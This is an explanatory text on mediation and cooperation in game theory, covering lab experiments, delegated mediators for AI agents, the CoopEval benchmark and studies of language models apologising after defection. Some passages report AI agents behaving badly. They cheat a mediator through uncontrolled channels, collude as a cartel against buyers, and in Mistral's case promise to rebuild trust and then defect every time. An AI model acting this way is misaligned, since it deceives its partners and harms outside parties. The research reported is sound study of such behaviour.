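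The parties would need some way to trust the program's random draws, but letting them see the draws would not work. Suppose the program proposes an equal split to a mixed pair when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.375, and to two strong states when it falls below 0.5. A strong state that sees an equal split and a draw of 0.2 knows it would have received the same proposal whether its opponent was strong or weak. It has learned nothing about its opponent, so it still expects 0.525 from war and rejects the proposal. Parties to blind bidding can check the result themselves afterwards, but here they would have to rely on the operator, or on an auditor who could see the draws and keep them secret.

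The program also can't stop the parties from negotiating after it walks away. In this example, it walks away only when both states have reported that they are strong, so each can infer from its refusal that the other is strong and that an equal split would suit them both. They could then settle without the mediator or start again with another one. The model rules this out by treating the refusal as a signal to fight, since a state that expects the other to attack can't secure peace by holding back. But if weak states expect a second chance after a refusal, the refusal no longer deters them from claiming to be strong. Real disputants may keep negotiating even if the program makes its own refusal final.

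### A test with a computer mediator

Casella and colleagues tested such a program in a laboratory at Columbia University, and made refusal final. They ran 12 sessions with 12 people each, most of them undergraduates. In every round, the computer paired players at random and anonymously, and told each of them privately whether they were strong or weak. Each pair had 100 points to divide. If they fought, only 70 points were left. A strong player took all 70 against a weak one, while two players of equal strength shared them. The probability of being strong was one half in half the sessions, as in the example above, and one third in the rest. Players earned 28 dollars on average, including a 10-dollar fee for showing up.

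After ten practice rounds without messages, every group played under three sets of rules:

- In 20 rounds of direct talks, players told each other that they were strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out, and they fought if the demands came to more than 100.
- In 20 rounds with a computer mediator, players sent the same messages privately to a program that followed the best rule for that session. The rule stayed on a screen in the room throughout.
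- In 30 rounds with a human mediator, the players took turns at mediating. They had no training and no published rule to follow.

Half the groups began with direct talks after the practice rounds, and half with the computer mediator. The results were as follows:

| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong** | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% |
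| Rounds that ended in peace | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| **A third of players strong** | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Rounds that ended in peace | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The computer mediator made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts. Under all three sets of rules, strong players mostly said they were strong. But the mediator produced no more peace than direct talks did. With ideal play, 87.5% of rounds with the program would have ended peacefully when half the players were strong, and 77.8% when a third were.

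When half the players were strong, most of the extra fights had two causes. Weak players who falsely claimed to be strong caused the program to end mediation more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. The mediator also relies on concealment when it proposes equal splits, and strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

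Casella and colleagues prove that this part of the rule is very fragile. Suppose that one weak player in ten lies. A strong player who is offered an equal split then has slightly more reason to think the opponent is weak, and expects 50.3 points from fighting, compared with 50 from accepting. Other strong players can make the same calculation. Once a player expects strong opponents to reject the split, accepting makes a difference only against a weak opponent, and fighting a weak opponent is worth 70 points. Every strong player should therefore reject every equal split, and peace falls from 87.5% to no more than about 56%, even if nearly everyone is honest.

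The real players were more peaceful than this reasoning predicts. Strong players accepted nearly 60% of equal splits, although so many weak players were lying that strong players should have rejected every one. The players' choices were not random, since 93% of strong players and 64% of weak players came within 5% of the most they could have earned given how the others behaved. Their errors reduced their earnings only slightly but caused many fights, because the rule leaves no margin for error.

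When a third of the players were strong, the program didn't use concealment, and peace still fell short. Many strong players claimed to be weak, or stayed silent, and then rejected what the program proposed. This didn't lower their score. Against a weak opponent, a strong player gets 70 points either by reporting honestly and settling or by lying and fighting. Casella and colleagues suggest that some players may have preferred to start the fight themselves rather than leave that choice to the computer.

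The human mediators' behaviour gives some support to Kydd's objection. They earned 60 points if the players accepted their proposal, 20 if a player rejected it, and 40 if they walked away, so they had a reason to walk away from hopeless cases. Yet in the sessions where half the players were strong, the mediators walked away only 36% of the time when both players claimed to be strong, compared with 50% for the program. Weak players were also less honest with them than with the program. But the human mediators were inexperienced, and the players didn't know what rule they followed, if any, so the lower honesty may not have come from the mediators' reluctance to walk away.

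Casella and colleagues propose changing the rule to leave some margin for error. With *m* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.42, the conditions for *m* and *h* both hold with a little room to spare. If everyone played as intended, peace would follow in 85.5% of cases, only two percentage points below the best rule. Strong players could then safely accept an equal split as long as no more than one weak player in eight lied, but there was far more lying than that in the laboratory.

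A rule that conceals nothing keeps the peace in 80% of cases when players are honest, and it tolerates much more lying. A strong player who receives an equal split should still accept it even if up to three quarters of weak players lie, provided that other strong players accept too. In a setting like this experiment, it may therefore be worth giving up the extra 7.5 percentage points that concealment could add. Casella and colleagues did not test either of these alternative rules, so it is unknown whether they would keep the peace more often than direct talks.

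The players were strangers who met for a single round and could choose only from a few fixed messages. A mediator who could explain why an equal split was reasonable, or who worked with the same people for months, might get different results. But states and litigants also lie, and they have more to gain by lying than students playing for about 28 dollars.

### When mediation adds nothing to direct talks

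In the oil field example, the states' secret is their strength, which affects what both of them can expect from a war. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, study disputes in which each side's secret affects only itself, such as how much it would suffer in a war or how much it cares about the prize. They prove that a mediator can't then achieve any outcome that the two sides couldn't have reached by talking directly, if three further conditions hold:

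- The mediator has no source of information except the parties.
- The mediator can't change the rules of the negotiation or offer rewards and punishments.
- Each party can always refuse a settlement and fight.

In their example, a state must decide how much of a territory to demand. It would win a war with probability 0.4, at a cost to itself of 0.1, so war is worth 0.3 to it. Its opponent would win with probability 0.6, at a cost that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and only the opponent knows which. War is worth 0.5 to an opponent with the low cost and 0.1 to one with the high cost.

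The first state can demand half the territory, which either kind of opponent would accept, or 0.9 of it, which only an opponent with the high cost would accept. The larger demand is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 from the smaller one, so the state makes the larger demand and accepts a 50% chance of war.

An opponent with the high cost could prevent nothing by admitting it, and would keep 0.1 of the territory. If the first state believed the opponent's cost was low, the opponent would keep 0.5, so it has a reason to lie. Sending the message through a mediator doesn't help. If the mediator's advice leads the first state to demand less from an opponent with a low cost, an opponent with a high cost will lie to the mediator to get the smaller demand. If the advice doesn't affect the demand, the opponent can safely be honest, but the mediator has achieved nothing.

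The mediator in the oil field example succeeds because uncertainty about the opponent's strength changes what a strong state expects from war. The state accepts half because its opponent might be strong too. In Fey and Ramsay's disputes, the uncertainty is about the opponent's costs. Those costs don't affect how the state itself would fare in a war, so concealing them can't make it more willing to settle.

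The same fact lets the parties replace even a mediator who uses random draws. In Fey and Ramsay's proof, each side simultaneously announces its costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5. Neither side can rig the result, because it is random as long as one of the numbers is. The parties then use it to select the proposal that the mediator would have made. If either departs from the plan, both fight. This public lottery would reveal what the mediator conceals in the oil field example, but here there is nothing useful to conceal.

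Many disputes involve both kinds of secret. Whether Jane dropped the camera's box affects what both she and John can expect in court, so a mediator who conceals what she admits might help them settle. How much John dreads a hearing affects only how bad going to court would be for him. If that is the only secret between them, a mediator who just carries messages and suggests terms can't achieve more than he and Jane could by talking directly. But the theorem compares the best that each method can achieve, and it assumes that the parties can talk. If they are too angry to speak to each other, a mediator may still help by getting them to talk.

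Fey and Ramsay also test their result against real conflicts by reanalysing a data set of 688 crises between 1937 and 1984. They find that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other forms of mediation helped. They also cite an experiment in which 212 students acted out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could offer rewards and punishments improved the students' average payoffs, but those who could only relay messages and discuss the options did not. However, both kinds of mediator made an agreement more likely. The theorem alone gives no reason to expect this from mediators who only relayed messages.

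The theorem does not cover mediators who have their own information. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments results from US intelligence and war games suggesting that neither would gain from a war. The parties still have to believe such a mediator, and Kydd argues that they may not believe one who wants peace whatever the terms. Fey and Ramsay cite estimates by Savun (2008) that mediation succeeds in 39.7% of cases when the mediator has a high level of outside information, and in 1.4% when the mediator has none. But Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and military alliances with the countries in conflict. Mediators with such ties can also offer and threaten more, so their higher success rate may be due as much to leverage as to information.

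## Can a mediator keep AI agents from fighting each other?

The two states in the oil field example fought because neither knew how strong the other was. AI agents can end up fighting even when they have full information about each other. Suppose Jane and John each leave the camera dispute to an AI agent, and the agents face the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table. Both agents have all the payoffs, but each does best by defecting. They lack a way to commit themselves to cooperating.

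In the 2000s, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a mediator that supplies this commitment. It can't force an agent to do anything, but an agent may let the mediator move for it. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), Tennenholtz points out that brokers in markets and routers in communication networks already act for others in this way. This mediator has more power than the ones discussed so far, since an agent that delegates must accept the move the mediator makes.

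### The mediator's rule

The mediator announces its rule in advance. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. Each agent then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate, defect or delegate. The payoffs are as follows, with Jane's agent first:

| | John's agent cooperates | John's agent defects | John's agent delegates |
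|---|---|---|---|
| **Jane's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Jane's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Jane's agent delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If John's agent cooperates or defects, Jane's agent gets the same by delegating as by defecting. If John's agent delegates, Jane's agent gets 3 points by delegating but only 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, and it always beats cooperating without delegating. The same is true for John's agent, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz adds that the two agents couldn't both do better even by changing their moves together, since no outcome in the table gives both of them more than 3 points.

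Without the condition in the rule, the mediator would cooperate for anyone who delegated, and John's agent could exploit Jane by defecting and collecting 5 points.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to defect gets 1 point whether it delegates or not. Second, an agent that cooperates without delegating gets nothing from a partner that delegates, because the mediator sees only who has delegated and defects against agents that haven't, whether or not they cooperate.

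A mediator that only gives advice can't secure cooperation in this game, because each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. Concealment helped in the oil field example because a strong state's best choice did depend on its opponent's strength. Advice can work if the agents move one after the other and neither knows who is first. The mediator then tells each to cooperate unless the other has already defected. An agent that defects gets 5 points if it moved second and 1 if it moved first, or 3 on average, which is no more than it would get by cooperating.

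Tennenholtz also describes a mediator that can influence agents only because they trust it to pay what it promises. Two agents must each choose a fast or a slow server, and both lose speed if they pick the same one. The mediator promises the first agent a large sum if both choose the fast server, and the second agent a large sum if both choose the slow one. The first agent now does best on the fast server whichever one the other picks, and the second does best on the slow one. They therefore choose different servers, so the mediator doesn't have to pay either of them.

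This trick is free only when the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not one. An agent gets 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, so the mediator would actually have to pay each agent 2 points to make cooperating worth as much. The delegated mediator achieves mutual cooperation without payments.

### A mediator that learns its rule

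For a game this simple, a person can write the mediator's rule by hand. In a longer game with more agents, nobody may know the best moves in advance. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev trained a mediator to find them using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Each agent learned from its own reward alone, while the mediator's reward was the total earned by the "coalition", the agents that had delegated to it.

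A mediator that only maximises this total can fail to get every agent to delegate when there are three. In a public goods game, each agent may put one unit into a pool, which doubles and is then shared equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1 unit. If two agents delegate and the mediator contributes for both, each of them gains 1/3, while the third agent contributes nothing and gains 4/3. The third agent would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

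An all-or-nothing rule would remove this temptation. If the mediator contributed only when all three delegated, an agent that stayed out would get nothing. But then a single stubborn or faulty agent could end cooperation for everyone. Ivanov and colleagues wanted a mediator that would also be useful to an incomplete coalition, so they had it maximise the coalition's total subject to two constraints:

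- An agent that delegates must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out.
- An agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by delegating.

The mediator has to serve the interests of each agent it acts for to meet the first constraint, and make an incomplete coalition's cooperation less useful to outsiders to meet the second. In the three-agent game, the best solution is for the mediator to contribute every time when all three agents delegate to it, but only 75% of the time when two do. The third agent's expected payoff from staying out is then 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining.

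During training, each constraint has a weight that rises for as long as the mediator violates it. When the mediator chooses a move for one agent, it is in effect maximising

the coalition's total reward + *a* × that agent's reward − *b* × the outsiders' rewards

where *a* and *b* are the current weights. (Each outsider has its own *b*.) Ivanov and colleagues stress that the last term doesn't mean the mediator punishes outsiders, only that the coalition cooperates less often when it is incomplete. The outsiders lose the benefit either way.

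The constraints made a large difference, especially in bigger groups. The table shows the average reward in the one-round public goods game, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| **10** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| **25** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

With three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time for a coalition of two, close to the ideal 75%.

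The mediator can do more if agents delegate for longer, but it resembles an arbitrator more the longer they give up the right to leave. In one two-round game, the first agent loses 1 point in the first round and gains 2 in the second if the agents cooperate, and gets nothing in either round if both defect. When the agents could decide again each round whether to delegate, the first agent delegated only 1% of the time in the first round. When a single decision covered both rounds, it delegated 99% of the time, because it would gain 1 point overall. In a ten-round public goods game with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved an average reward of 0.48 when agents could leave after any round, and 0.99 when they delegated for the whole game.

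The constraints keep agents delegating to the mediator, but they don't ensure equal rewards. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 points and itself nothing. A mediator without constraints chose the sacrifice because it gave the highest total, 5 points rather than 4, and the second agent stopped delegating. The constrained mediator chose cooperation about 60% of the time and sacrifice about 40%, and both agents nearly always delegated.

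Under that mixture, the first agent gets about 3.2 points on average and the second about 1.2, only slightly more than the 1 point it would get if both defected. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair in the sense that no agent that delegates does worse than it would alone, but the second agent's owner might want a stronger guarantee.

### CoopEval

The agents in those experiments learned over many games what delegating would bring them. A language model has to work this out from a written description. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran what they describe as the first test of a delegated mediator with language models, and compared it with three other ways of encouraging cooperation. They used four social dilemmas:

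- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2 points each and mutual defection 1. A lone defector got 3 and its partner 0.
- In the public goods game, three players could contribute to a pool that grew by half before they shared it equally.
- In the trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided whether to share the returns. They got 10 points each if both cooperated and 4 each if neither did.
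- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices matched, each seller earned that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earned the lower price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2 dollars.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. They hid the names of the games and gave the moves neutral labels so that a model couldn't recall a textbook answer. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

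Without any help, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four kinds of mechanism:

- Repetition: the same players met again with an 80% chance after each round, and saw each other's moves from the last three rounds. This lets them retaliate, and forgive.
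- Reputation: players changed partners every round but saw a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players could delegate their move.
- Contracts: players could agree on payments to one another that depended on their moves. For example, if a defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay its partner 2 points, cooperating becomes the better move whatever the partner does.

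The models designed the mediator themselves. Each proposed a rule for which move the mediator would make if one player delegated to it, if two did, and so on. The players then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. They played the game once, with delegation to the winning mediator as an extra move. Players chose contracts in the same way, but a contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

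The table shows the average score as a percentage of the gain from full cooperation. Zero means the players earned no more than if all had defected. Tewolde and colleagues report the overall averages, and the figures for each game are rescaled from their average scores.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
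| **Reputation, fuller record** | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| **Repetition** | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| **Mediation** | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| **Contracts** | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Theory does little to predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't establish which equilibrium the models will reach. In practice, reputation worked worst, and showing models more of the record made it slightly less effective. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet.

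Contracts did better than mediation on average, but nearly all of the difference came from the public goods game. In that game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed made contributing the best move whatever the others did. The models were worse at designing mediators for it. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed mediators in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Players who delegate also have to guess whether the others will, whereas everyone who has signed a contract knows that the others have signed too.

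This guess matters more in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a well-designed mediator makes delegating safe because it defects if the other player doesn't delegate. No mediator can make delegating safe in the trust game. If only the investor delegates, the mediator should invest on its behalf only if the partner will share, but the mediator doesn't know whether the partner will.

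Much of the shortfall came from the weaker models. With mediation available, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 86%, while Qwen scored 58% and GPT-4o only 24%. In some of its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified delegating as the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude averaged 2.08 points with a mediator, more than the 2 points each player gets from mutual cooperation, so it must sometimes have benefited from a partner's one-sided cooperation. The partner may have cooperated without delegating, or delegated to a badly designed mediator that cooperated even when only one player delegated.

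Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a market in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 7% to 2% because defectors drove out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99% or more. This suggests that selfish competition needn't destroy cooperation if agents have a good mechanism. But users in the simulation could choose only among the same six general-purpose models, none of which was built to exploit a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests of purpose-built agents to future work.

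### Evasion, trust and collusion

In both sets of experiments, an agent that delegated gave up its move, because the researchers' software made the move for it. Ivanov and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent can't pretend to commit and then act on its own. Outside the laboratory, an agent might hand one trading account to the mediator and open another.

Suppose both agents in the camera dispute delegate, but Jane's agent then defects through a channel the mediator doesn't control. Jane's agent gets 5 points if the mediator misses this, and 1 if the mediator detects it before making its own move and defects for John's agent as well. If *c* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating earns 5 − 4*c* points on average, compared with 3 for honest delegation. The mediator therefore has to catch at least half of all attempts in time to keep cheating from paying off. Ivanov and colleagues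 suggest that cryptography might provide another way to hold agents to their commitments.

Some moves can't be delegated; Tennenholtz notes, for example, that members of Israel's parliament can't give a mediator their right to vote. Road traffic is an easier case, because drivers already let navigation software choose their route. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, studies such mediators with different amounts of information and finds that a natural class of them can achieve fair and efficient outcomes that no group of users would gain by abandoning.

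The agents must also trust the mediator to follow its rule. Suppose Jane's agent expects John's to delegate, but thinks there is a chance *p* that the mediator secretly works for John and will cooperate for her while defecting for him. Delegating is then worth 3 × (1 − *p*) to her and defecting is worth 1, so her agent should delegate as long as *p* is below two thirds. That standard of trust is surprisingly low, but it depends on the stakes. In Ivanov and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection is worth 0 and being betrayed is worth −5, so an agent should refuse to delegate if *p* is above two sevenths. An agent responsible for a country's defence would have far more to lose. Neither experiment tested this kind of trust, since the mediators always carried out the moves they had chosen or announced.

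All the players in CoopEval also knew one another's payoffs. Delegation solves the commitment problem, but it doesn't reveal private information. If only Jane's agent knew the lowest price she would accept for the camera, the mediator would have to ask, and the agent would have the same reason as Jane to overstate it. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to AI agents too, as long as they are free to refuse a deal.

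Finally, an agreement that is good for the agents may be bad for everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude. In the traveller's dilemma, one of the games they use, "cooperation" means that two sellers both charge the highest price instead of undercutting each other. A mediator that achieves a perfect score in this game has organised a cartel at the expense of buyers, who are not players and so cannot delegate a move to the mediator.

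## When should an automated agent forgive?

AI agents that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation without delegating their moves to a mediator. In CoopEval, language models cooperated far more when they kept meeting the same partner, since an agent that cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds. But software fails, messages arrive late, and agents misread each other's moves, so some defections are accidents. An agent therefore needs a rule for when to stop retaliating.

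### How one mistake starts a feud

Suppose Jane and John become regular trading partners, and their agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table once a week. Both agents use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. This simple rule won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. In week 3, a software fault makes Jane's agent defect (C stands for cooperate and D for defect):

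| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jane's agent** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| **John's agent** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

John's agent retaliates in week 4, Jane's agent retaliates for that in week 5, and they keep alternating. Each now gets 5 points one week and nothing the next, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 it got when both cooperated. Only another mistake can change the pattern. If John's agent cooperates by accident in week 6, both go back to cooperating. If Jane's agent defects by accident that week, both then defect every week.

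The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that, over a long enough game, two such agents do no better than if they chose their moves at random, which with these payoffs means an average of 2.25 points per round. Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011) gives a formula for the expected score when agents sometimes misread each other. If each misreads one move in a thousand, they average 2.91 points per round when the game lasts about 100 rounds, but 2.29 when it lasts about 10,000. People who trade once a week will never play that many rounds, but automated agents might do so in a day.

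### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation. After a defection it retaliates most of the time, but it sometimes cooperates anyway, with probability

*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}

Here *T* is the payoff for defecting alone (5), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for cooperating alone (0). Per Molander worked out this limit in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later made the strategy well known.

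Each half of the formula protects against a different kind of cheating. An agent that defects once gains 2 points that week, then loses 3 the next week if its partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *g*. A single defection therefore brings no net gain on average if *g* is at most 1/3. An agent that always defects gets 5 points when its partner forgives and 1 when it doesn't, which averages no more than 3 if *g* is at most 1/2. The rule takes the smaller number, so the agent forgives one defection in three. (The encyclopedia's text gives 25%, but its formula gives 1/3.) If both agents follow this rule, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

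More forgiveness would end feuds sooner, but it would also reward cheating. Suppose John's agent forgave half of all defections. Jane's agent could then defect every other week, earning 5 points in those weeks and an average of 1.5 in the weeks between. Its overall average would be 3.25 points a week, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, while John's agent would average only 2. If John's agent forgave one defection in three instead, Jane's agent would average 3 points with the same pattern, no more than it would get by cooperating.

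Predictable forgiveness is even easier to exploit. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, beat ordinary tit-for-tat in a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of being altered. But an opponent that knows the rule can defect every other move without facing retaliation, and would average 4 points per move to its partner's 1.5.

How much forgiveness is safe also depends on the other agents' strategies. Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which successful strategies multiplied and every move carried some risk of error. In most runs, unconditional defectors took over. But when the starting population included a strictly retaliatory strategy very close to tit-for-tat, that strategy drove out the defectors, and generous tit-for-tat then replaced it. A generous agent may therefore depend on less forgiving ones to keep defectors rare.

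Nowak and Sigmund revised this conclusion after letting strategies take account of their own last move as well. Steady cooperation emerged in 90% of the new runs, but strategies close to one called Pavlov dominated nearly 92% of those cooperative runs. Pavlov repeats its move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. If two Pavlov agents are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. Against a constant defector, however, Pavlov cooperates every other round, so the defector averages 3 points, as much as a cooperating partner would get.

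Models with other rules also favour some forgiveness. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who take turns and sometimes err. They found a cooperative outcome dominated by a strategy they call Forgiver, although populations could also settle on constant defection or on never forgiving. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021), players can revise their moves until a deadline, and limited retaliation helps keep their payoffs high despite occasional mistakes. An agent with many partners may need to forgive even more. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) reach this conclusion in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* for players whose simultaneous games affect one another.

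These results hold only when mistakes are fairly rare. If nearly half of all moves are errors, an agent can learn almost nothing about its partner's strategy from the partner's last move, and it does best by defecting every time.

### Contrition and GRIT

Generous tit-for-tat requires the victim to make the sacrifice that ends a feud. Contrite tit-for-tat requires it of the agent that made the mistake, which accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the table above, Jane's agent would then cooperate in week 5 instead of defecting. John's agent would also cooperate that week because it copies her agent's move from week 4, so the feud would end.

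*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares generosity and contrition in tournaments and simulations. Generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, but contrition restores cooperation faster among players who have. A contrite agent also retaliates against every unprovoked defection, so it is harder for cheats to exploit.

But an agent can be contrite only if it knows it was at fault. Suppose Jane's agent cooperated in week 3 and John's agent misread the move as a defection. His agent retaliates, hers sees an unprovoked defection, and each believes the other started it. A mediator with access to both agents' records could end the feud by showing them what happened.

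All these rules suit agents that were cooperating until something went wrong. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to get out of long-standing hostility. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension and names a small concession it will make by a certain date. It makes the concession on time, in a way the other side can verify, and invites a response without demanding one. It makes several such concessions even if the other side does nothing, and larger ones if the other side reciprocates. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself, and it answers an attack with no more force than the attack requires.

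Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists tested parts of GRIT in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with students who played the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The students generally cooperated more with an opponent that followed GRIT than with one that played tit-for-tat. Announcing a concession helped build trust when the opponent then kept its word. However, a simulated opponent loses nothing when someone exploits its concessions, while a government, or an agent managing someone's money, may be unable to absorb the losses from several unanswered ones.

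### How language models respond to defection

An early test with language models found very little forgiveness. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated after that. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. It behaved the same way when the researchers relabelled the moves, changed their order or replaced points with dollars.

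GPT-4's continued defection looks like a grudge, but it might also be exploitation. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. In another version, they told it the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it began cooperating again in round 3. A mediator might get some models to resume cooperation just by pointing out that a defection could have been an accident.

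*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models apologise for defecting, and whether they then cooperate. The researchers paired Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each with a copy of itself. They told the agents how the opening round had ended instead of having them play it. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and chose a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. If it apologised, it also wrote a message of up to 30 words. The agents saw each other's answers before making their next move.

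The agents received penalty points, so lower scores were better. In one version, each agent received 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers recorded 8,640 of these exchanges, and in most of them they told the agents about an earlier round and who had apologised in it.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised when they had defected and rarely when they had not. Mistral also apologised to partners that had exploited it. When there was no earlier round, Mistral and its partner apologised every time, and both then defected.

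In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. The table shows how often each agent cooperated in the next round after one had exploited the other and then apologised.

| | Apology only: offender | Apology only: victim | Offered compensation | With compensation: offender | With compensation: victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
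| **Claude** | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini** | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| **Mistral** | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

The "apology only" columns come from the first experiment, where compensation wasn't available. Gemini's results in the second experiment give the best hint that compensation helps. Its victims cooperated after all 8 compensated apologies, but after only 4 of the 22 without compensation. Gemini transferred 5 points on average, which split the 10-point penalty equally.

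Claude showed the opposite pattern. Both agents cooperated after 9 of its 16 uncompensated apologies, but after only 3 of its 14 compensated ones. The models chose when to compensate, so Ufeoshi and colleagues don't claim that compensation caused any of these differences.

Some of the broken promises may have been misunderstandings. The prompts labelled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", but Claude sometimes urged its partner to choose Option A in order to cooperate. In one exchange, it apologised for exploiting its partner, took over 2 penalty points and proposed that both choose Option A. They did, which meant that both defected.

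Mistral's behaviour was more damaging. In the second experiment, after its partner had exploited it, Mistral apologised and promised to rebuild trust, then defected, in all 30 exchanges. Its partner cooperated in 21 of them and lost out as a result.

GRIT depends on agents keeping the promises they announce, and some of these models often broke theirs. A mediator working with such agents should not treat an apology as the end of a conflict. It could ask both agents to delegate their next move to it as part of the apology, so that neither has to rely on the other's promise. Each exchange ended after one more move, so the study doesn't show whether an agent that apologised would have accepted retaliation without striking back, as contrite tit-for-tat requires.

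### Forgiving, excusing and forgetting

GPT-4 resumed cooperation when it had reason to think the defection was a mistake. As most philosophers use the words, this is closer to excusing than to forgiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes the common view that someone who forgives still judges that the other person did wrong and had no good excuse, but no longer holds it against them. If the courier crushed Jane's camera, John wasn't to blame, and she can excuse him. If John packed it carelessly because he couldn't be bothered, she has something to forgive. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of all defections at random, without judging whether they were deliberate.

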